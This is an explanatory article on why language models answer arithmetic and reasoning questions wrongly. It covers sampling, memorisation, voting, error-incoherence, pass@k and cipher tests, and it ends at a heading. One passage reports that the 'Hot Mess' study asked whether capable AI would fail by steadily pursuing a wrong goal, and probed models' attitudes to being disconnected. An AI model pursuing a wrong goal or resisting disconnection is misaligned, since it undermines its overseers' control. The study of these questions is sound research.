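# Why language models get reasoning and arithmetic questions wrong: memorised text, sampling variation and reasoning failure

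## Four explanations of a wrong answer

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question by writing a reply piece by piece. The reply is sometimes wrong, even on sums and puzzles that most people find easy, and researchers disagree about why. One popular explanation is that the model only samples from text it has memorised, so a wrong answer is an unlucky sample. Other explanations are that the model follows a real method but occasionally makes a mistake in applying it, or that it has no correct method for the problem. The remedy depends on the cause, because asking again will often fix an unlucky sample but won't help if the model has no correct method.

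### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. In the first stage of training, developers have it predict the next token in what The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) describes as essentially all the text on the internet. They adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, learned from the training data (the "learned distribution").

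For a given prompt, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. At $T = 1$ the program draws from the learned distribution unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most probable tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. In greedy decoding, the limiting case as $T$ approaches 0, the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random.

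In an old riddle, a farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 die, so 9 are left. If the wording is changed so that 9 die, the answer becomes 8. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to 8, 0.20 to 9 and 0.10 to 7 on the changed version, it will be wrong 30% of the time at $T = 1$. The probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at $T = 2$. Greedy decoding returns 8 every time.

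But if the first two numbers are swapped, so that 9 has the 0.70, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the right answer from 20% of replies to 7%, and greedy decoding eliminates it. Temperature controls how closely the output follows the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The answer a model gives most often to a repeated question is its modal answer. When the modal answer is wrong, the error is systematic, and asking again will not remove it.

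Most answers are many tokens long, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, $p(y_1 \ldots y_n \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{t-1})$, where $x$ is the prompt. Each token becomes part of the input for the next. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and can then use them to produce its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the technique to 2022, when researchers found that worked examples in the prompt, or just the request to "think step by step", improved answers to simple logic and maths problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such steps without being asked. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training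 method. The model writes steps and an answer to a practice problem, an external checker tests the answer, and the model's parameters are updated to make outputs with correct answers more likely. This process typically doesn't reward the model for getting the intermediate steps right.

With a chain of thought, the probability of a final answer $a$ is a sum over all the chains $c$ that could lead to it:

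$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)$$

A wrong answer from greedy decoding doesn't quite prove that the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model can open its working in three ways, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the 0.40 opening leads to a wrong answer. Greedy decoding always takes that opening because it is the most probable, so it is always wrong. Random sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a majority vote (sample many answers and keep the most common) will pick the right answer.

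The evidence that a model's chain of thought records what went wrong is weak. In 2025, Quanta Magazine reports, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open reasoning models had minimal causal effect on their answers to maths questions. Kambhampati and colleagues checked models that other groups had trained to imitate the working of search algorithms, where a program can test every step. A significant fraction of the traces were invalid, and some of the invalid ones still ended in the right answer. A mistake in the working may therefore be unrelated to a mistake in the answer.

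A long chain of reasoning does not show that the model is calculating. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether recent models reproduce memorised values of molecular properties digit for digit. It found significant retrieval in 47 of 264 test cells at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 89 in the main run. The models recalled more when they reasoned more, but the experiments did not establish why.

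With sampling switched on, every output, right or wrong, is a draw from the learned distribution, so "it was only sampling" explains an error no better than it explains a success. A full explanation must include how probable the wrong answer was and why training left it with that probability. It must also specify the kind of variation involved. Repeated answers to the same prompt can differ because tokens are chosen at random, which is called decoding variation. Success can also vary between questions that need the same steps but contain different numbers or names, as in Apple's GSM-Symbolic test of school word problems. This question variation persists under greedy decoding. Correctness can also vary within a single answer, when one step is wrong but the steps around it are correct.

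### Memorisation and generalisation

Memorisation, broadly, means producing an answer because that answer or a close variant was in the training text. The strictest definition requires a verbatim match. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for this by splitting a training passage in two, giving the model the first part and checking whether it reproduces the second exactly. Looser definitions allow near-copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the number of edits needed to turn the output into the training text, divided by length, must be below a threshold. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several partly overlapping sources.

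A remembered solution pattern is an even looser form of memorisation. A model trained on thousands of problems about two trains approaching each other may reproduce the usual steps with new numbers, even if no sentence of its output matches any training document.

Generalisation means producing correct answers to questions whose answers were not in the training text. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) ties it to finding underlying patterns in the training data and using them to generate something new. This is hard to separate from remembering a solution pattern, because patterns vary in how widely they apply. A pattern that works only for trains is close to memory, one that works for any two moving objects is less so, and one that works for every problem of that mathematical form is the method itself. *Memory Dial* (2026) cites survey work that places memorisation on a spectrum from exact recall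 to "distributional reuse". *Reason to Rote* (2025) also reviews arguments that a model must memorise rare cases in order to generalise well.

Matching an answer to the training text doesn't show where on this range it falls, because a model can produce the same text without having been trained on it. A better test compares a model trained on the passage with one that wasn't, and counts the passage as memorised only if the first model reproduces it and the second doesn't. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applied this test to Python functions. OLMo-3-32B, which was trained on the functions, completed 1.6% of them nearly verbatim. The comparison model completed 1.2%, either because its training data included near-identical code or because boilerplate is predictable. Only 0.5% of the functions counted as memorised under the two-model test.

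Xiong and colleagues use "perfect memorisation" for the far end of the range, where a model gives probability only to inputs it has seen and so generates text by picking training examples at random. Taken literally, "it samples from memorised text" describes this case, which no real model matches. Real models reproduce even duplicated passages far less often than perfect memorisation would predict, and a perfect memoriser could respond to the altered sheep riddle only if someone had already written it down. The defensible version of the claim is that memorised text shapes the distribution, without specifying how much or for which questions.

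### One wrong answer, four causes

Suppose a model answers the altered riddle with 9. At least four different things could have happened.

The wrong answer could be an unlucky draw. In that case, the model gives most of its probability to 8 but happened to sample 9, and it would most likely answer 8 if asked again. Statisticians call this kind of error variance, as opposed to bias.

Alternatively, familiar text could have raised the probability of 9. The original riddle is well known and its answer is 9, while the altered version is rare, so training may have left 9 with more probability than the new wording warrants. This effect needn't come from one stored passage. Accuracy can also rise when the correct answer is a more likely string of text, even if the required steps are the same. This is called a text-probability effect.

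A wrong answer could also be a slip, in which the model follows a sound procedure but gets one step wrong. For example, it might correctly set up 17 − 9 but get a result that is off by one. Slips matter more in longer tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability $q$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $q^n$, so a model that is 99% reliable per step gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a model may fail at the same step every time, for instance whenever a subtraction involves borrowing.

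The last possibility is that the procedure is wrong or missing. A model might have picked up the rule "when a riddle mentions animals dying, give the last number", which solves the original riddle but fails on the altered one. Or it may have no rule and produce something that only looks like an answer.

The output is 9 in all four cases, so a single wrong answer gives almost no evidence of its cause. The explanations also overlap. "Unlucky draw" describes how one output relates to the distribution, while the other three describe how the distribution got its shape. A random slip is an unlucky draw at one step, and a rule like "give the last number" may come from familiar text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes a related distinction between models that fail a task outright and models that seem competent until a minor change to the question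 makes them fail. Outright failure best fits a missing procedure. Instability under small changes could result from either the pull of familiar text or a procedure that covers only some cases.

The popular claim joins two of these explanations, an unlucky draw ("samples") and the influence of familiar text ("from memorised text"). Either can occur without the other. If a model gives 9 a probability of 0.99 because of the old riddle, the error comes from memory rather than luck, and greedy decoding will always return 9. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.70 and spreads the rest over 6, 7 and 10 because its subtraction is unreliable, a wrong answer is an unlucky draw that doesn't involve memorised text. The two can also combine, when a remembered answer is less probable than the top choice but random sampling selects it. This is known to happen with verbatim text. Xiong and colleagues cite a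 finding that randomised decoding nearly doubles the leakage of training data compared with greedy decoding.

### Who has argued for what

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the costs and risks of ever larger language models. It describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and without reference to meaning. The description is mainly about meaning, though people often cite it as a theory of why models get things wrong. In *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) stresses that its claims concern what generated text is grounded in, and that the text has no intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's mind behind it. A system could lack all of these and still subtract correctly.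 The paper therefore lends some support to the idea that familiar text pulls models towards wrong answers, but it does little to show whether a given error comes from sampling, a slip or a missing rule.

Mitchell and Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", have not dropped it. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, Mitchell (2026) defended it that March as a name for the logical mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. Bender published her own update the same year. The Argument objects that the phrase described models with little training beyond next-token prediction, which are nothing like today's. That is a good reason not to treat a 2021 description as evidence about a 2026 system, but it doesn't show that later training removed models' tendency to follow familiar text.

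Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, has made the more testable claim that models perform "approximate retrieval". He argued this in a September 2023 blog post for Communications of the ACM, and at greater length in March 2024. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) defines approximate retrieval as reconstructing a completion word by word from probabilities, whereas a database looks up an exact record. On this view, a model cannot be relied on even to memorise a complete answer, and the mixing involved in reconstruction makes its output both novel and wrong.

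His main evidence was a planning test. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard exercise in stacking blocks. His group then replaced the names of the actions and objects with obscure ones, without changing the logical structure. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, though ordinary planning software can still solve the renamed problems. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not using a procedure that operates on the structure of the problem. It is weaker evidence for choosing between the remaining explanations, because a learned procedure that depended on ordinary words would fail in the same way as a retrieved answer.

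Kambhampati has since revised part of this view. In 2024 he saw nothing to suggest that models could do principled reasoning. By 2025 he and his colleagues accepted that reasoning models do significantly better on such problems, and attributed the gain to training that compiles the checker's verdicts into the model's parameters. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval was still his working hypothesis for reasoning models. He placed it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, and thought that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm".

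The defenders of learned procedures hold more varied views. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that models can already reason after next-token training, and that later training teaches them when to do it. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) grants that models lack understanding in the demanding philosophical sense but still counts what they do as reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made the strongest claim, telling Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He was referring to the model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. No stored solution existed for it to recall. But OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's working, which is weak evidence for a claim about how it solved the problem.

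That result also raises doubts about "approximate retrieval" as a concept. If the term covers assembling a new proof from fragments of old mathematics, it is hard to say how it differs from generalisation, and harder to say what observation would count against it. The renaming test was valuable because there the hypothesis made a prediction that could have turned out false. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) takes a middle position that is probably nearer the truth for current systems. It found that both processes contributed to the same answers, and that reasoning tended to dominate in larger models, in maths and logic, and after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct results. If so, the useful question about a particular error is which explanation accounts for most of it. The table shows what each explanation predicts under seven tests, assuming it acts alone.

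| Test | Unlucky draw | Pull of familiar text | Slip in a sound procedure | Wrong or missing procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the same question many times | The right answer is the commonest | A strong pull brings back the same familiar wrong answer | Random slips scatter; a step that always fails gives the same error each time | A wrong rule repeats its error; with no rule, answers scatter and none is reliably right |
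| Use greedy decoding | Usually right | Still wrong if the familiar answer leads | Cures a slip only where the correct token was the likeliest at that step | Still wrong |
| Change the numbers | Success rate stays about the same | Success falls as the question moves away from well-known versions | About the same, if the new steps are equally hard | Wrong throughout, except where the bad rule happens to give the right result |
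| Make the right answer a less likely string, with the same steps | No change | Accuracy falls | No change | No change: still wrong |
| Lengthen the task | Gradual decline, which a majority vote partly repairs | Decline where longer versions are rare in the training text | Gradual decline, near $q^n$ if steps fail independently | Failure at every length, or collapse beyond the lengths that the rule covers |
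| Inspect the network | A working calculation, with the right token in the lead | Signals for a familiar answer that compete with the calculation or replace it | The right calculation, with a fault at one step | A different calculation, or none |
| Search the training text | No special link to the wrong answer | The wrong answer, or a near-copy of the question that has it, is common | No special link to the wrong answer | Few worked examples of the method, or many that fit the wrong rule |

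## Asking the same question many times

The most direct way to find out whether a wrong answer was an unlucky draw is to send the model the same prompt many times, say a hundred, and count the replies. The counts estimate the probability the model gives each answer and show whether the right answer is the most likely one.

If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 replies is right about 85% of the time, and a vote over more replies is right more often still. If another model is right only 20% of the time, a vote over 25 replies is right about four times in 10,000. Voting favours the answer a model gives most often, so it removes most of the first model's errors but makes the second model's errors more frequent.

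When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it gets 30% of the replies and seven wrong answers get 10% each, a vote will usually pick it. If one wrong answer gets the other 70%, the vote will almost always fail, even though the model's accuracy on single replies is 30% in both cases. Voting also takes many replies when two answers are almost equally common. If they split 51% to 49%, a vote of 25 replies picks the more common answer only about 54% of the time, and reaching 95% takes nearly 7,000 replies.

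Voting over sampled answers became a standard technique after Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published it in 2023 as "self-consistency". The vote counts only the final answer of each sampled chain of thought. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues recount in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that the method brought large gains on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. Voting can beat a single reply only if there are questions where the right answer is the model's most common one but the model still often gives a wrong one. The large gains therefore show that a good part of those models' mistakes on GSM8K came from sampling variation.

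Voting does not correct other mistakes, however many answers are sampled. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for 1025 modulo 57, the remainder after dividing 1025 by 57, and told to answer with the number only, it gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The remainder is 56, because 57 × 17 is 969. Neither 58 nor 59 could be the remainder, since both are larger than 57. Someone who asked twice might well get two different replies and conclude that the model was picking at random from numbers around the right answer, but the right answer had at most 1% of the probability.

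The same test covered every number from 970 to 1025. GPT-4.1 did better at the low end of the range, and its most likely answer was usually within 3 of the correct one, often with more than 80% of the probability. For 1018, where the remainder is 49, it gave 52 a probability of 60% and 53 a probability of 40%. Near misses like these look more like a rough calculation that lacks an exact last step than like recall of a stored answer, which would have no particular reason to be close to the correct one. But the instruction to give only a number stopped the model from writing out the division, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 does when it can.

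### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding needs only one reply, but it can miss the answer a model would give most often if sampled many times, as in the earlier example with three ways to begin. It also isn't perfectly repeatable in practice.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A language model computes its scores from many additions, which graphics chips carry out in parallel. The order can depend on how many requests the server is processing in the same batch, so other users' requests can slightly change the scores for yours.

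These differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small change in rounding reverses the order, so greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and the rest of the text can then change too. This could happen at many points in a long chain of thought. Joshi and colleagues cite measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

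Engineers can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has shown how to rewrite the calculations so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. The model then gives identical output every time, but somewhat more slowly. Companies that serve models can still change the model behind a name without notice. Joshi and colleagues think perfect repeatability is the wrong goal because a single fixed reply hides the distribution behind it. Their argument is reasonable for diagnosing errors, since a thousand identical greedy replies contain no more information than one, and you can't tell from them whether the second choice had a probability of 0.499 or 0.001.

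### How much of the error is random

A vote gives a verdict on one question. Comparing whole models needs a number for how much of their error is random, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took one from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance's share of the total over a set of questions $q_i$:

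$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means almost all its mistakes are inconsistent. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For AI safety reasons, the team wanted to know whether very capable systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

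In the summer of 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 model. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 replies per question, which was enough for stable averages over a whole question set but not necessarily for a stable estimate on any one question.

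Their main finding is that error-incoherence was higher for questions the models reasoned about for longer. In the software task, it rose with the number of actions. Questions that take more reasoning also tend to be harder, so they also split the replies to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer replies were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were markedly less consistent.

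That comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A long argument may be able to make more answers to a question seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. A model may also write more because its first attempts lead in different directions. The paper has some evidence for this second explanation. When the team used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the inconsistency, allowing more reasoning should have increased it.

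The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easiest questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The team collected 320 replies from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Averaging, like voting, reduces random error but not systematic error.

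### What variance's share measures

The measure has a closer link to ordinary accuracy than its name suggests. Suppose a reply scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model is right with probability $p$. The average score is then $p$, and the correct score is 1, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{error} = 1-p.$$

For a single question with two outcomes, variance's share of the error (the variance divided by the error) is $p$, the chance of getting the question right. The paper scores SWE-bench this way, one unit test (a small automatic check on the code) at a time. Its figure for the whole benchmark is therefore an average of pass rates, with more weight on the tests that the model often fails.

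This makes rising error-incoherence hard to interpret. If a model goes from answering a question correctly 5% of the time to 40%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.05 to 0.40, though most people would call that progress. A similar effect may explain why error-incoherence rises with model size on hard questions but falls on easy ones. On hard questions, a larger model may sometimes succeed where a smaller one always fails, which raises the measure. On easy ones, it may reliably answer the questions that a smaller model sometimes missed, leaving only errors that every model makes in the same way. The paper does not establish the mechanism.

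When the measure covers many questions, it gives information that accuracy doesn't. A model that is right half the time on each of ten questions scores 0.5. A model that is always right on five and always wrong on the other five scores 0, though its accuracy is the same. The link to accuracy also can't explain the result for long and short replies, because accuracy was about equal in both. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper called the length result obvious because harder tasks bring more mistakes and so more variance. That doesn't necessarily follow, because in the two-outcome algebra the share falls as a question gets harder.

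With four options, wrong answers can also be spread across different options, which raises variance without changing accuracy. The next table applies the squared-error version of the measure to five made-up distributions. The paper's main figures use a formula based on how much one probability distribution differs from another, but its results were similar with both formulas.

| Replies to one question | Variance's share of error | Result of a very large vote |
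| --- | --- | --- |
| Right 60%, one wrong answer 40% | 0.60 | Right |
| Right 40%, three wrong answers 20% each | 0.60 | Right |
| Four answers, 25% each | 0.50 | No reliable winner |
| Right 45%, one wrong answer 55% | 0.45 | Wrong |
| Right 20%, one wrong answer 80% | 0.20 | Wrong |

A model that guesses at random among four options scores 0.50, higher than a model that is right 45% of the time. A high score therefore shows that the answers vary, but not that the right answer is the most common one. Unlucky draws, random mistakes in a sound procedure and pure guesses all count as variance.

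On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 replies came from ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three replies for each set, so the variance there mixes decoding variation with the effect of changing the prompt. The software and safety tasks repeated one prompt unchanged, and the rise with length appeared in them too, so the changing examples can't account for all of the rise.

In the paper's cleanest-looking experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger. The models used greedy decoding, and the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, so the experiment measured variation between questions rather than decoding variation.

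Published criticism has mostly been about model size and the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a writer who posts as RobertM argued that the word suggests muddled thinking, when the definition only compares two parts of the error. A model with almost no error of either kind could still score close to 1. He also thought that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models got larger, or their consistency did not change, and that the paper and its publicity picked out the exceptions. He accepted that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with the length of the task.

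One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He called the link with length "extremely robust", and pointed out that errors became less consistent as intelligence rose in two of the three settings in the paper's summary of model size. Those two settings are weak support for a claim about language models' answers, because one is the search experiment with greedy decoding and the other is a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence or by coherence. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues fairly describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

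### Rare right answers and lucky guesses

Between a right answer that leads and a right answer that never appears, there is a wide middle ground where it comes up once in a hundred or a thousand tries. Voting can't find such answers. Researchers look for them with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ replies is right. If each reply is right with probability $p$ and the replies are independent, the chance of solving the question is

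$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At $p$ = 0.001, a thousand tries solve the question 63% of the time.

Asking the same question many times can make weak models look surprisingly strong. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a very small model, on MATH, a set of hard maths problems. The model solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 57% with 10,000 attempts at each. It may have been able to do the maths all along and only needed enough chances. Or it may have been guessing, since anyone who makes 10,000 guesses will hit a lot of right answers, particularly when many problems share the same few answers.

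To separate the two, Yona and colleagues built a guesser that doesn't use the question. It lists the most common answers in MATH's training problems and gives the top $k$ for every test problem. With 1,000 guesses, it solved 73% of the test problems, more than any Pythia model they examined. Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, reached 97% with 1,000 real attempts. When they kept only ten of Llama's attempts and replaced the other 990 with common answers, the mixture still reached 91%. So Llama solved most of the problems it could solve within a few tries, and blind guessing could have produced much of the apparent gain from the remaining hundreds.

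The comparison slightly favours the guesser, whose 1,000 guesses are all different, while a model often repeats itself. Reading the model's working helps to show whether a correct answer was luck. Yona and colleagues checked ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found that nine came from faulty reasoning. On a problem about two cyclists riding towards each other, for example, the model multiplied by a 5 that was not in the question and happened to get the correct answer, 5. Brown and colleagues had earlier checked 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B on the easier GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. A rare right answer from a weak model on a hard problem is therefore mostly luck, but stronger models can reach one through valid reasoning that they seldom produce.

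Asking the same question many times matters for a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded correct final answers. With one attempt per question, the trained models did much better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the original models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

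Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct answers already in the distribution more likely, without adding new kinds of reasoning, and that the model loses some correct but rarely used routes to an answer. To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, they took GSM8K questions that the model got right less than 5% of the time before the training and read the working behind every correct answer. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions. On harder competition problems from the 2024 AIME, they found one for five of six, after setting aside one unclear case. They also tested programming tasks, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the checks.

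The claim that an answer is "already in the distribution" needs a limit on the number of attempts, because the softmax gives every token some probability, and enough random typing would eventually produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on what turns up within 128 to 1,024 attempts. That is a reasonable limit for a study of where ability comes from. But for someone who needs an answer, a model that is right once in 500 tries, with no sign of which try is right, can't do the problem in any useful sense. Training that raises the rate to nine in ten gives that person something new, even if every step was possible before.

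The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the training methods of the time and suggested that larger-scale training might do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against their claim for training that follows a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems.

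The finding adds a kind of error that does not fit neatly under either "unlucky draw" or "missing procedure". If the untrained model reaches a valid solution once in 100 tries, a correct method is available to it. But a wrong answer will normally win the vote, so by that test the error is systematic. A wrong most common answer is therefore not enough to show that a model has no way of solving a problem, since it may have a method that it rarely uses.

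### Consistency on easy questions

The best models of late 2026 usually answer simple questions correctly, and researchers have begun to measure how consistently they do so. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 elementary prompts, such as simple arithmetic or counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The best score on this measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

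Part of the drop follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, and fails independently each time, gets four out of four right only about 89% of the time. The choice of questions also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text, so the exam's headline figures are weaker evidence about arithmetic and reasoning than they seem.

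The prompts come in families of four, each made up of a starting question and three close variants. The top five models got at least one right answer in every family, so complete inability doesn't explain their mistakes on these tasks. The combined consistency score can't show the cause, because it mixes repeated tries with changes to the question. A model that gets each of the four versions wrong a quarter of the time will usually fail the family, and a model that always gets three right and the fourth wrong will always fail it. The first model's errors are random, and a vote across repeated tries would fix them. The second model makes a systematic error on one version, which only repeated tries on each version separately would reveal.

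## Ciphers and unfamiliar number bases

Repeating a question can show that an error is systematic, but not what causes it. To look for the cause, researchers have kept the method of solution fixed and changed only how familiar the text or the task is. Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and continue from A after Z, suit this well. With a shift of 13, "lamp" becomes "ynzc", and counting back 13 places from each letter recovers it. With a shift of 12, it becomes "xmyb", and decoding takes the same steps with one place fewer per letter.

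Ciphers that shift each letter by 12 or 13 places are about equally hard, but shift 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. Because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, the same shift both encodes and decodes. People on internet forums use shift 13, under the name rot-13, to hide puzzle hints and spoilers, but they don't use shift 12 this way.

### Likely answers and common tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model's mistakes should reflect its original training in next-word prediction. They predicted that probability would affect accuracy even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where it should be irrelevant. Accuracy should be higher when the task is common in the training text, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text.

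They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 0, mostly without asking for written steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary news sentences at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and at least half at shift 13, but below 3% at every other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Tutorials often start with 1, and Julius Caesar used 3.

A person who could decode shifts 1 and 3 would have no trouble with shift 2, where GPT-4 scored 2%. So when GPT-4 answered directly, it wasn't using a method that worked for any shift. How often a shift appears in web text doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3 than at 13, which is by far the most common of the three in C4. GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from C4.

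McCoy and colleagues tested whether the likelihood of the answer affects accuracy by keeping the shift at 13 and changing the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in shuffled order. It also did better on likely answers when reversing a list of words, scoring 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a jumble. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, it scored 21% on likely ones and 11% on unlikely ones.

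The team changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely word. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", "otters" as "others", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Both models gave the more likely word more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

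The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of text. For an exact decoder, only one candidate fits, so the second factor makes no difference. A model estimates the fit less exactly.

Suppose "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" at the end of that sentence, and the model's decoding gives "owl" a fit of 0.9 and "own" a fit of 0.05. The scores are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for "own", so "own" gets 98% of the probability. If better decoding reduced the fit of "own" to 0.0001, "owl" would get 90%. The preference for likely text is the same in both cases, but it is much more likely to cause an error when the decoding is vague. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

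At shift 10, GPT-4 could hardly decode. Its answers were on average 68 single-character changes from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 at shift 13. It sometimes produced famous lines instead, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the formula, because the second factor determines the answer when the first contributes almost nothing.

### Separating three influences on one cipher

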